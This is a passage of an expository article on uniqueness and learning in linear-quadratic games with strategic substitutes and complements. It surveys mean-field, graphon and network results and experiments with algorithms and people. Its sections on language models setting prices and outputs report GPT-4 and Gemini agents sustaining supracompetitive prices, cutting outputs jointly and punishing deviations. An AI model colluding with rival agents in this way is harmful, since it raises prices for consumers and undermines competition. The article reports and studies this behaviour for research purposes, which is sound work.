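Only the first row depends on the variance. With substitutes, the equilibrium stays unique when actions have a floor or a ceiling because, as in the Cournot game, the average best response never rises with m, so it equals m at only one point.

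When a population includes both positive and negative weights, a floor on actions can create a second equilibrium. Suppose half the agents have weight 5 and a = 3, and the other half have weight −3 and a = −1. Without a floor, everyone chooses 0.5. A floor at zero adds an equilibrium in which the agents with weight 5, whose actions are substitutes, choose 0 and the agents with weight −3 choose 2. The mean weight is 1 and the variance is 16, twice the limit for monotonicity. A variance below that limit would rule out a second equilibrium, which the mean weight alone cannot do.

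### Mean-field games

*Mean-field games* extend this setting to decisions over time. In a continuum of players, each player controls a state, such as a position or a stock of wealth, and the player's cost depends on the distribution of everyone's states. Lasry and Lions introduced these games, and Huang, Malhamé and Caines did so independently.

The best-known condition for uniqueness is *Lasry–Lions monotonicity*. If G(x, μ) is the cost of being at x when the population has distribution μ, the condition requires

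∫ (G(x, μ) − G(x, ν)) d(μ − ν)(x) ≥ 0

for any two distributions μ and ν. In the game with equal weights, the part of the cost that depends on others is kxm. The integral is then k times the squared difference between the two means, so the condition holds for substitutes of any strength and fails for complements of any strength.

Uniqueness follows from comparing two equilibria, μ and ν. Players in μ do at least as well against μ with their own actions as with those from ν, and players in ν do at least as well against ν with their own actions as with those from μ. Adding the two comparisons shows that the integral cannot be positive. With substitutes it must then be zero, so the two equilibria have the same mean and every player has the same best response in both.

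When the weights differ, each player's weight becomes part of its state, and the integral is the change in the average of kx multiplied by the change in the average of x. Some changes make this product negative. In the household example, the average of x can rise by 1 while the average of kx falls by 16. If all the weights are positive, dividing each player's cost by its weight removes the problem, as it did for finitely many players.

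*Displacement monotonicity* compares how players' marginal costs change as they change their actions. For the full cost ½x² + kxm − ax, it is the monotonicity condition for the game matrix, with equality allowed. With equal weights it requires k ≥ −1, so it holds for weak complements as well as substitutes.

Lasry–Lions monotonicity and displacement monotonicity correspond to different ways of going halfway between two outcomes. Half the population could follow each outcome, or every player could choose the average of their two actions. *Mean Field Games of Controls* (2022) explains that in potential games, Lasry–Lions monotonicity means that the potential is convex when populations are mixed, and displacement monotonicity means that it is convex when each player's actions are averaged. Here the potential contains the average of ½x² and the term ½km². Mixing populations leaves the average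 of ½x² at the midpoint of its values in the two outcomes, so convexity requires k to be non-negative. Averaging each player's actions lowers it below that midpoint, so k can be slightly negative, which allows weak complements.

Neither the Lasry–Lions condition nor displacement monotonicity implies the other. *Mean Field Games systems under displacement monotonicity* (2021) points out that a cost that does not depend on other players always satisfies the Lasry–Lions condition, but is displacement monotone only if it is convex.

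*On monotonicity conditions for Mean Field Games* (Graber and Mészáros, 2022) adds two further conditions. One concerns a summary of the population, such as its average. When players respond to an assumed value of the summary, their responses produce a new value, and the condition limits how much the new value can rise when the assumed one rises. In the household game, assuming an average of m produces an average of ā − k̄m, so the condition is k̄ ≥ −1. It holds for the population with variance 36, where both older conditions fail.

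Graber and Mészáros also show that even a strong form of Lasry–Lions monotonicity does not guarantee a unique equilibrium. In their example, everyone starts at the top of a symmetric hill of costs, which is higher when more people stay near the top. The whole population can move left or move the same distance right, and both are equilibria with the same cost. This cannot happen in the linear-quadratic game, because each agent has only one best response.

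### Mean-field games with complements

*Submodular Mean Field Games* (Dianetti, Ferrari and colleagues, 2019) studies the opposite sign. A cost is *submodular* if the added cost of raising one's own state falls or stays the same when the others' states shift upwards. For the term kxm, this means k ≤ 0. Submodular *costs* make actions complements, which can be confusing because the article's introduction links submodularity with substitute goods.

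As with finitely many agents, there is a smallest and a largest equilibrium. Under additional continuity and boundedness assumptions, repeated best responses starting from the lowest and highest feasible population paths converge to them. Equilibria can exist even when costs depend discontinuously on the population, for example when players want to finish near 1 if the average is at least zero and near 0 otherwise. *A unifying framework for submodular mean field games* (2022) extends this approach to a broader range of problems.

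The result does not guarantee a unique equilibrium, and in the linear-quadratic case an equilibrium may not exist at all. Dianetti and colleagues therefore require bounded controls in that case, just as the static game needs a ceiling on actions when complements are strong. They cite a known counterexample to existence when controls are unbounded.

| Condition | Equal weights | Unequal weights |
|---|---|---|
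| Lasry–Lions monotonicity | k ≥ 0 | Fails |
| Displacement monotonicity | k ≥ −1 | σ² ≤ 4(1 + k̄) |
| Graber and Mészáros's condition on the average | k ≥ −1 | k̄ ≥ −1 |
| Submodular costs | k ≤ 0 | No positive weights |

### Graphon games

In most large populations, people react to some groups more than to others. A *graphon* is a symmetric function W(x, y), with values between 0 and 1, that gives the strength of the link between agents x and y in a continuum. Graphons are limits of large networks in which a positive fraction of all possible links exist. Agent x reacts to the integral of W(x, y) times y's action over all agents y, which is the population average when W is 1 everywhere.

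Neuman and Tuschmann (2025), in *Stochastic Graphon Games with Interventions*, study such games when actions vary over time and with chance. Their linear-quadratic case covers both signs of the coupling. Their players maximise payoffs, and their coupling β is −k here. Their general theorem guarantees a unique equilibrium when |k|λ_1 < 1, where λ_1 is the largest eigenvalue of W. This condition does not depend on the sign of k, so when W is 1 everywhere, it requires |k| < 1 even for substitutes.

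In the linear-quadratic part, however, Neuman and Tuschmann assume only βλ_1 < 1, which every game of substitutes satisfies. This condition is too weak to guarantee a unique equilibrium. Suppose the population has two halves, with W = 0 within each half and W = 1 between them, so the eigenvalues are ½ and −½. With k = 2 and a = 1, the halves play the earlier two-agent game at k = 1, in which any two actions that sum to 1 form an equilibrium. For substitutes the condition should be k|λ_min| < 1, as on a finite symmetric network.

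Neuman and Tuschmann also prove that equilibria on large networks approach the graphon equilibrium when the networks converge to W in the *cut norm*, which compares the total link weight between any two groups of agents. If one draws N agents at random and links them according to W, the error shrinks roughly as N^(−1/4), apart from a logarithmic factor. The error bound for a given sequence of networks contains the factor 1/(1 − |k|λ_1), so it weakens near the sign-blind threshold even when the actions are substitutes.

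The sign of the coupling determines how a planner should spend a limited budget for changing agents' standalone levels. As on a finite symmetric network, equilibrium multiplies each pattern in a by 1/(1 + kλ), where λ is the pattern's eigenvalue. Let W equal 0.2 within each half of the population and 0.8 between the halves.

| Pattern | Eigenvalue | Multiplier for k = −1 | Multiplier for k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
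| Both halves move together | 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 |
| The halves move in opposite directions | −0.3 | 0.77 | 1.43 |

If there are no spillovers that leave incentives unchanged, total equilibrium payoff is half the sum of squared actions. Under Neuman and Tuschmann's formula, a planner with a large budget then spends most of it on the pattern with the largest multiplier. With complements, the planner raises everyone's standalone level *a*, while with substitutes it widens an existing difference between the two halves by raising *a* in one and lowering it in the other.

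*Graphon games and an idealized limit of large network games* (2025) proves that equilibria exist in graphon games, including those with more than one equilibrium, without requiring best responses to be a contraction. It contrasts this with Parise and Ozdaglar's 2023 work, which uses an eigenvalue condition to obtain a contraction and focuses mainly on unique equilibria. The 2025 article includes an example with several equilibria that uses a variant of linear-quadratic payoffs.

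### A threshold in random networks

A graphon leaves out the random irregularities of a finite network. Shende, Vasal and Vishwanath (2021), in *A Phase Transition in Large Network Games*, ask how strong a systematic pattern must be to show up in the equilibrium despite this noise. Their network is X + θuuᵀ, where X is a large symmetric matrix of random noise, u is a unit vector describing the pattern and θ is the pattern's strength. The eigenvalues of X fill the range from −2s to 2s, so s measures the strength of the noise.

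When a = 0 and the curvature of each agent's cost equals the network's largest eigenvalue, the equilibrium is the eigenvector for that eigenvalue, up to scale. As the network grows, the squared overlap between this eigenvector and u tends to zero if θ is below s, and to 1 − s²/θ² if θ is above s. This limit is 0.56 at θ = 1.5s and 0.75 at θ = 2s. Simulations with 2,000 agents follow this curve closely. A second type of network, in which the pattern multiplies the noise, has a similar threshold.

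By the payoff formula this is a game of complements, although the article labels positive links as substitutes. The sharp transition depends on the game being exactly at the complements threshold, cρ = 1. Well below the threshold, the equilibrium changes smoothly with θ, and even a weak pattern has some effect if it overlaps with a. Noise centred on zero also produces many negative links, so the leading eigenvector can have entries of both signs, which conflicts with the article's assumption that actions are non-negative.

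The underlying result about eigenvalues is still useful for substitutes, because the noise is symmetric around zero. A pattern of strength −θ pushes the lowest eigenvalue from −2s to −(θ + s²/θ) once θ exceeds s. If there are 1,000 agents and each pair is linked with probability ½, the lowest eigenvalue is about −32, so the game with substitutes is monotone for weights up to about 0.032 per link. If the agents are instead split into two equal groups, with link probability 0.45 within groups and 0.55 between them, then θ = 50 and s ≈ 15.8. The lowest eigenvalue falls to about −55, and the limit on the weight falls to 0.018. If the two probabilities differed by less than about three percentage points, the lowest eigenvalue would stay at about −32. For complements the limit is about 0.002 with or without the split, because it depends on the average number of links.

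### Networks that change every round

In online markets, the connections between sellers change with each day's customers. *Gradient Dynamics in Linear Quadratic Network Games with Time-Varying Connectivity and Population Fluctuation* (Al Taha, Rokade and Parise, 2023) studies gradient play when the network is redrawn at random, independently in every round.

If every agent kept a constant step size, actions would keep fluctuating, because each new network changes the direction of adjustment slightly. Al Taha and colleagues therefore let the steps shrink, for example in proportion to 1/t in round t. The step sizes must add up to infinity, so that actions can move any distance, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise averages out. In a linear-quadratic game, marginal cost is linear in the network, so its expected value is the marginal cost on the *expected network* Ḡ, whose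 links are the averages of the random ones. With probability one, play converges to the equilibrium on Ḡ.

For one action per agent and a common weight k/N on each link, their condition is that |k|/N times the spectral norm of Ḡ is below 1, regardless of the sign of k. But the proof uses this condition only to obtain strong monotonicity, so for substitutes on a symmetric expected network, k|λ_min(Ḡ)| < N is enough.

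The two meanings of "complements" are easy to confuse in the main example. Customers buy certain products together, so the products are complements. But the prices are strategic substitutes, because when one seller raises its price, demand for the other products falls and their sellers want to charge less. In the simulations, two products are complements with probability 0.8 if they are in the same category and 0.3 if they are in different categories, and k is 0.4. Each seller needs to know only how many customers came and how much it sold. With many sellers split equally between the categories, the equilibrium prices are about 0.64 and 4.28, compared with 1 and 5 if there were no joint purchases.

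The equilibrium on Ḡ is usually not an exact equilibrium on a given day. If actions are at most 1 in absolute value and |k| = 1, Al Taha and colleagues' bound guarantees with 95% probability that no agent could gain more than 0.41 by deviating that day with 100 agents, or 0.05 with 10,000. The bound is the same for both signs of k.

Agents can also be absent at random. Each agent then scales up its step to make up for missed rounds, and play converges to the equilibrium of a network in which each agent's influence is multiplied by its probability of being present. If everyone is present 90% of the time, this is equivalent to reducing k by a tenth. Occasional absence therefore raises equilibrium prices slightly in the market example, but would lower everyone's actions in a game of complements with positive a.

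## Learning algorithms and people under each sign

Two firms that sell partly interchangeable products can compete by setting outputs or prices. In the linear duopoly of Singh and Vives, outputs are strategic substitutes and prices are strategic complements, even though the products and customers are the same. Under both signs, the equilibrium is unique and best responses converge to it. So if players behave differently under the two signs, the reason must be how they learn or what they stand to gain.

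### One market, either sign

Let each firm's price be p_i = α − q_i − dq_j, where q_i is its own output, q_j is its rival's and d is between 0 and 1. Production costs nothing. A firm that sets its output earns (α − q_i − dq_j)q_i, so its best response is

q_i = ½(α − dq_j).

If the firms set prices, solving the two demand equations for the outputs gives

q_i = (α(1 − d) − p_i + dp_j)/(1 − d²).

The firm maximises p_iq_i, and its best response is

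p_i = ½(α(1 − d) + dp_j).

The best-response slope is −d/2 for outputs and +d/2 for prices, so K is d/2 in the output game and −d/2 in the price game. Since |K| is below ½, both games satisfy every uniqueness condition for two agents. In both, each round of simultaneous best responses multiplies the size of a deviation from equilibrium by d/2.

The stakes differ, however. For α = 60 and d = ½:

| | Firms set outputs | Firms set prices |
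|---|---|---|
| Slope of the best response | −¼ | +¼ |
| Equilibrium price | 24 | 20 |
| Profit per firm in equilibrium | 576 | 533 |
| Profit per firm if they maximise the total | 600 | 600 |
| Profit from the best one-off deviation | 625 | 675 |
| Profit of the firm that did not deviate | 550 | 450 |

The collusive price is 30 in both games. Collusion raises profits by 4% when firms set outputs and by 12.5% when they set prices, but in the price game a firm also gains more by cheating and loses more when its rival cheats. An experiment that compares the two markets therefore changes the payoffs from colluding and cheating as well as the sign of the coupling. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) gives the tougher competition in prices as its reason for studying firms that set prices.

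With more than two firms, best responses behave very differently in the two games. If N firms set outputs, each round multiplies a common deviation by −d(N − 1)/2, so for d = ½ simultaneous best responses stop converging at five firms, much as in the earlier Cournot cycles. If they set prices, the multiplier is

d(N − 1)/(2 + 2d(N − 2)).

This is below ½ for any number of firms, because each firm's demand becomes more sensitive to its own price as competitors are added.

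### Learning without regret

Firms may not know the demand curve or even how many rivals they have. A common minimal assumption is that they learn with *no external regret*, which means that in the long run, a firm's average payoff is at least as high as if it had played the best single action in every round, given what the others did. Many algorithms have this property, and the firms need not all use the same one.

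The linear-quadratic game allows a short proof of when such learners reach equilibrium. Let x* be the equilibrium and w = x − x* the deviation in some round. Agent i's cost in that round exceeds the cost of playing x*_i by F_i(x)w_i − ½w_i². Adding over agents and using the variational inequality at x*, the total excess is at least

wᵀ(½I + KG)w.

If the symmetric part of ½I + KG has only positive eigenvalues, every round the agents spend away from equilibrium adds to their total regret. So if their average regret goes to zero, the share of rounds they spend more than a given distance from equilibrium also goes to zero.

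For equal weights on a symmetric network, the condition is k|λ_min| < ½ under substitutes and |k|ρ < ½ under complements. Both limits are half those for a unique equilibrium. Beyond them, agents can have no regret even while their actions fluctuate around an equilibrium in which everyone is active. Under complements, all actions rise and fall together, and under substitutes, neighbours' actions mostly move in opposite directions. Each agent does better than it would with any fixed action, because its changes are well matched to the others'. Some no-regret algorithms could fluctuate like this forever.

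The linear duopoly is within the limit for both signs, since d/2 is below ½. Versions with more firms are also within it, whether the firms set outputs or prices. As long as d is below 1 and demand is linear over the range in which firms experiment, all no-regret learners end up near the equilibrium.

*On the convergence of regret minimization dynamics in concave games* (Even-Dar, Mansour and Nadav, 2009) proves a more general result about average play. A game is *socially concave* if some positively weighted sum of payoffs is concave in everyone's actions and each player's payoff is convex in the others' actions. If all players of such a game have no external regret, their average actions converge to an equilibrium. Linear Cournot competition with any number of firms is one example of a socially concave game.

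Cournot competition with identical products is at the limit, with k = ½ and λ_min = −1. The excess cost is then at least half the square of the deviation in *total* output, but this bound doesn't restrict how the firms divide that total. Shi and Zhang (2019), in *No-Regret Learning in Cournot Games*, state a stronger result: with concave demand and convex costs, each firm's output converges except in a vanishing share of rounds. They credit Nadav and Piliouras (2010) with the case of linear demand.

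The claim about individual outputs fails in the simplest case. Let two firms have a = 1, so that each produces 2/3 in equilibrium. Suppose instead that they take turns, one producing 1 while the other produces 1/3. Total output is always at its equilibrium level, and each firm earns on average what it would have earned by always producing 2/3, its best fixed output. Neither firm has any regret, even though their individual outputs never converge. If marginal costs rise with output, or if the products differ slightly, alternating becomes costly and individual outputs converge too.

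### When the lowest price wins everything

As d approaches 1, the price game stops resembling a linear-quadratic game. When products are identical, all customers buy from the cheapest firm, so the best response to almost any price is to undercut it slightly. In equilibrium, prices are at or just above marginal cost, even with only two firms.

No-regret learners need not reach this outcome. Suppose that customers will buy one unit in total at any price up to 1, that production costs nothing, and that two firms always post the same random price, which is at least p with probability 1/(ep) for p between 1/e and 1, where e ≈ 2.718. The average price is 2/e, so each firm earns 1/e on average from its half of the market. A firm that always charged p instead would win the whole market whenever its rival's price was higher, but it would still earn only 1/e on average, so no fixed price does better.

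Each firm thus earns 37% of the monopoly profit, although the only equilibrium profit is zero. Nadav and Piliouras found profitable outcomes of this kind for linear demand, according to *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (Maiti, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Maiti and colleagues extend the result to every demand function that does not rise with price, on a grid of possible prices. They prove that two firms can each earn at least 1/(4e²) of the monopoly profit, or about 3%, and compute that the best case is close to 1/e of it for several common demand functions.

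More firms make these outcomes much less profitable. In the example above, N no-regret firms can together earn at most Ne^(1−N) times the monopoly profit, which is 74% of it for two firms, 41% for three, 20% for four and 9% for five. Maiti and colleagues prove that the decline is exponential for any such demand function. In Cournot competition, by contrast, no-regret learning leads to the equilibrium price with any number of firms, but that price falls as firms enter.

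A stricter form of learning removes the high prices. An algorithm has *no swap regret* if it could not have earned more by replacing any one of its prices with another every time it charged that price. When the common price is high, a firm would gain by replacing it with a slightly lower one. Two such learners therefore earn at most about one step of the price grid, and with three or more firms, only two need to learn this way. Prices may still be high when one such learner faces a rival that has no external regret but may have swap regret.

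These results concern what *can* happen, and Maiti and colleagues stress that theirs does not establish whether a given algorithm will find the profitable pattern. Projected gradient ascent satisfies a stronger condition than no external regret, and *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games* (2025) proves that in price competition on a grid, this condition rules out everything but equilibria if at least two firms share the lowest cost. By contrast, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) finds that prices end up close to the monopoly level if one firm commits to any no-regret algorithm and its rival then chooses a pricing policy that does well against it.

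### What reinforcement learners do

Q-learning algorithms estimate the long-run value of each action from experience. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) runs them in a linear Cournot duopoly with price 10 − Q, a unit cost of 1 and whole-number outputs from 0 to 9. Two independent Q-learners ended at an average of 2.95 units each, less than a tenth of the way from the equilibrium output of 3 to the collusive output of 2.25. They had no memory of past actions and could not punish a rival for raising output.

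The survey also sets up a price duopoly with demand 10 − 2p_i + p_j, where the equilibrium price is 4. Comparing this market with the output market does not isolate the effect of the sign, because the best-response slopes also differ in size, at −½ for outputs and +¼ for prices. On the grid, the steeper slope gives the output game two extra equilibria, (2, 4) and (4, 2), while the price game still has one.

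Most experiments on algorithmic collusion use prices and *logit* demand, in which market shares shift smoothly as prices change. Prices are again complements, as in the linear game, but best responses are curved. Q-learners with memory have sustained prices above equilibrium in this market. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that the result depends on the details of the algorithm, and that Q-learners that try enough random prices do not collude. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) cites Q-learning experiments that ended in collusion in both price and quantity competition, so high pricing is not confined to complements.

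In the broadest recent comparison, *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven learning algorithms with each other and with themselves in markets where the lowest price wins, running each pairing ten times. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached prices near the competitive level. The main exception was UCB, an algorithm that favours options whose value is still uncertain. Two copies of it kept prices 93% of the way from marginal cost to the price ceiling.

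Pairs of algorithms that used the rival's price to work out what every other price would have earned became competitive within the first 10,000 periods, while pairs that learned only from their own profits took a median of 600,000. A market of these slower learners could therefore be away from equilibrium for a long time, even if it eventually gets there.

### Language models setting prices

Language models can follow a best-response rule if told to, but firms are more likely to ask them just to maximise profit. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes the best-known experiment, in which Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 agents compete for 300 periods in a logit duopoly. The researchers told the agents to maximise long-run profit and gave them a rolling record of recent periods. The agents kept prices above equilibrium.

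An earlier experiment, *"Guinea Pig Trials" Utilizing GPT* (2023), used the linear demand of Singh and Vives. GPT agents that could not communicate settled on prices between the equilibrium and collusive levels.

Bichler and colleagues show that the prices two agents reach depend heavily on how the agents are set up. In one set-up, the model receives the full recent history, including its rival's prices, and sets a price every period. Two such agents kept prices close to the joint optimum under logit demand. When the lowest price won the whole market, they still kept prices above the competitive level, but by a smaller margin. In the other set-up, the model receives a summary of its own results and, every 25 or 50 periods, outputs a probability distribution over prices. Two agents of this kind lowered their prices to the competitive level in the winner-takes-all market.

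In the logit market, agents that issued distributions still kept prices high if they saw the raw history and the rival's prices, so the form of the output alone did not explain the difference. Of the changes tested singly, hiding the rival's price and summarising the history had the largest effects, although individual runs varied widely. Agents with the full history often wrote about how the rival would react, and sometimes rejected a profitable price cut because it might lead the rival to cut prices later.

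### Language models setting outputs

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that language-model agents that set outputs do not stay close to equilibrium, and so that the sign of the coupling does not decide whether they cooperate.

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had two Gemini agents play a linear Cournot game. Each agent earned 15 minus total output on each unit it produced, so the equilibrium was 5 units each and the joint optimum was 3.75 each. Both started at 5. In the second round, the first agent cut its output to 4, which lowered its own profit from 25 to 24 and raised its rival's to 30. The rival then cut its output to 4 as well, although its best response would have been to expand to 5.5. By the fifth round, both agents were producing 3.75 units and earning about 28.

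The agents also punished increases in output. When the experimenters raised one side's output to 5.625, the other agent raised its own back to 5, then returned to 3.75 after the first side cut its output to 2.5. Cooperation faded near the announced last round.

Agents told to maximise only the current round's profit went to the equilibrium, while agents told to maximise the total over many rounds changed their actions very slowly. Yao and colleagues give an example prompt for cooperative play, from a related resource-sharing game, in which they point out the gain from joint restraint and recommend signalling and punishment. With more than two agents, cooperation survived if everyone could see individual outputs, but play became erratic if they saw only the total, even though the total is all that matters for profit.

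Deshpande and Jacobson had GPT-4 agents choose both output and investment, without suggesting that they cooperate. The agents saw only their own past results, the price and total output. In nine duopoly runs of 300 periods, the average price over the last 50 periods ranged from 110% to more than 180% of the equilibrium price, and some firms produced only half their equilibrium output. Against a rival that always played its best response, GPT-4 converged to equilibrium in all three runs, which makes a simple failure to optimise a less likely explanation for the high prices.

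In three runs with five firms of different sizes, prices were 12% to 32% above equilibrium. The four largest firms produced less than in equilibrium and the smallest produced more, as expected when actions are substitutes and the others cut back. When the two largest firms had to play best responses, the price fell almost to the equilibrium level.

The price in this experiment was proportional to total output raised to a negative power ε, so demand was not linear. With this demand, the outputs of two equal firms are substitutes if ε is between −1 and 0, but a firm with a large enough market share wants to produce more when its rival does. The result is therefore evidence about quantity competition in general, and applies only roughly to the linear game.

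### People forecasting prices

Experiments with people have isolated the sign more carefully. Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009), in *Price Stability and Volatility in Markets with Positive and Negative Expectations Feedback*, put six people in each market and asked them to forecast its price for 50 periods. They paid them for accuracy. Apart from small random shocks, the price was

60 ± (20/21)(average forecast − 60).

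With the minus sign, a high average forecast lowers the price, as when producers make more because they expect a good price. With the plus sign, a high average forecast raises the price, as when investors buy an asset because they expect it to appreciate. Since the best forecast equals the price, forecasts are strategic substitutes in the first market and complements in the second. In both markets, the slope is about 0.95 in absolute value.

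Prices converged quickly to 60 in the markets with negative feedback. With positive feedback, forecasters soon agreed with one another, but often on the wrong price, and many markets went through long, slow swings.

Simple adaptive learning does not explain the difference, because if everyone forecast the last observed price, deviations would shrink by about 5% per period under either sign. An explanation needs a forecasting rule whose effect depends on the sign. If everyone forecasts the average of the last two prices, deviations shrink by about 31% per period under negative feedback but only 3% under positive feedback. If everyone instead expects the latest price change to repeat, positive feedback produces waves about 29 periods long that die out slowly. Under negative feedback, the same rule makes each swing more than twice as large as the one before, which gives forecasters good reason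 to drop it.

The payments also give people less reason to correct a shared mistake under positive feedback than under negative feedback. If all six forecast 70, the price is 69.5 under positive feedback, an error of half a unit, and 50.5 under negative feedback, an error of almost 20. Under positive feedback, someone who knew the equilibrium was 60 and forecast it while the other five forecast 70 would be off by 8, while the others would be off by only 2. The no-regret condition reflects the same difference. After allowing for each person's own effect on the price, the total weight on the others' forecasts is about 0.94 under complements. This is well above the limit of ½, so people can raise and lower their forecasts together without regret. Under substitutes, the weight on each other person's forecast is only about 0.14, which is within the limit.

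### Adjusting to a shock

Fehr and Tyran (2008), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction*, studied how people setting prices in a small group adjust to an anticipated monetary shock. When prices were strategic substitutes, participants moved to the new equilibrium very quickly. When prices were complements, adjustment was slow and cost participants more.

One explanation, which Haltiwanger and Waldman developed in the 1980s, requires only that some people be slow to adjust. Suppose that half of a large group leave their prices 1 unit above the new equilibrium, and the rest choose best responses to the average price. If the slope is +½, the flexible half set their prices 1/3 of a unit above equilibrium, and the average is 2/3 above it. If the slope is −½, they set their prices 1/5 below, and the average is 2/5 above. A rational person therefore gains by imitating the slow ones under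 complements and by offsetting them under substitutes.

Fehr and Tyran also asked participants what prices they expected. Participants anticipated the new equilibrium under substitutes but expected prices close to past ones under complements. The sign thus affected how people formed their beliefs as well as how their actions combined. An account that assumes the same share of slow people under both signs omits the effect on beliefs.

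### Cooperation between two people

Errors that cancel or reinforce one another cannot explain every difference between the signs. In *Cooperation in Experimental Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes*, Potters and Suetens (2009) had pairs play games in which both players would gain by leaving the equilibrium together. They designed the games to be comparable apart from the sign, unlike the price and output versions of the linear duopoly. People cooperated significantly more under complements. Some pairs reached full cooperation sooner, but most of the difference came from pairs that never fully cooperated.

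Best responses explain the players' move towards the joint optimum better than random mistakes, which would move players away from equilibrium in both directions. Under complements, even a selfish player partly follows a cooperative move, which may encourage the first player to continue. In the linear duopoly with d = ½, for example, if one firm raises its price from 20 to 24, its selfish rival's best response rises from 20 to 21. Under substitutes, a selfish player moves the opposite way, which the first player may take for exploitation. If one firm cuts its output from 24 to 20, its rival's best response rises from 24 to 25.

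Longer experience can outweigh this effect. *From Imitation to Collusion* (Friedman, Huck and colleagues, 2013) reports a Cournot experiment in which people did not know how profits depended on output but saw every firm's output and profit. Output rose to highly competitive levels within 50 periods. By period 100 it was falling, and it passed the equilibrium without settling there and eventually reached strongly collusive levels.

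Friedman and colleagues attribute the first phase to imitation of the most profitable rival. When the price is above cost and unit costs are equal, the most profitable firm is always the one that produces the most, so copying it raises output. This mechanism does not involve cancelling errors. A shorter experiment would have missed the later collusion. Together with the language-model results, that collusion suggests that strategic substitutes make cooperation harder to start but do not prevent it.

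### Wrong models of the network

Agents on a network often misjudge who influences them. *Learning, Misspecification, and Cognitive Arbitrage in Linear-Quadratic Network Games* (Zhu and Han, 2026) studies agents who observe a noisy measure of the total influence on them but attribute it to the average action of a few neighbours. Each agent estimates a coefficient θ_i that makes this average fit what it observes, then chooses its best response.

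Zhu and Han conclude that ignoring relevant neighbours moves the outcome away from the Nash equilibrium. In their model, however, each agent can choose θ_i freely, so as long as the average it watches is not zero, the best-fitting θ_i exactly reproduces the average total influence. The agent therefore responds to the correct influence even though its model is wrong, and the resting point is the Nash equilibrium. A wrong model would matter if θ_i could not adjust fully, or if the agent used the model to predict the effect of a change in the network. Zhu and Han's condition for learning to converge is a limit on a spectral radius and, like the sign-blind test, is the same for substitutes and complements.

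The sign does matter if agents keep misjudging each other's influence. Suppose all agents have a = 1, the others' weights on each agent add up to 0.9 in absolute value, and everyone underestimates this influence by a tenth. Under substitutes, each agent chooses 0.55 instead of 0.53, an error of 5%. Under complements, each chooses 5.3 instead of 10, an error of 47%.

A shared bias has a similar effect in the forecasting markets, where forecasts that are always 1 unit above the resulting price end up 21 units above the equilibrium of 60 under positive feedback and about half a unit above it under negative feedback. In a duopoly with slopes of ±¼, a shared 1-unit bias in the firms' actions raises them by 1.33 units under complements and 0.8 under substitutes. If errors reinforce each other under complements, the two cases should therefore differ greatly when the coupling is close to the complements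 threshold and only slightly when it is weak. This explanation fits the forecasting experiment well, but in weakly coupled markets like this duopoly, the stakes and what players can observe are likely to matter more.
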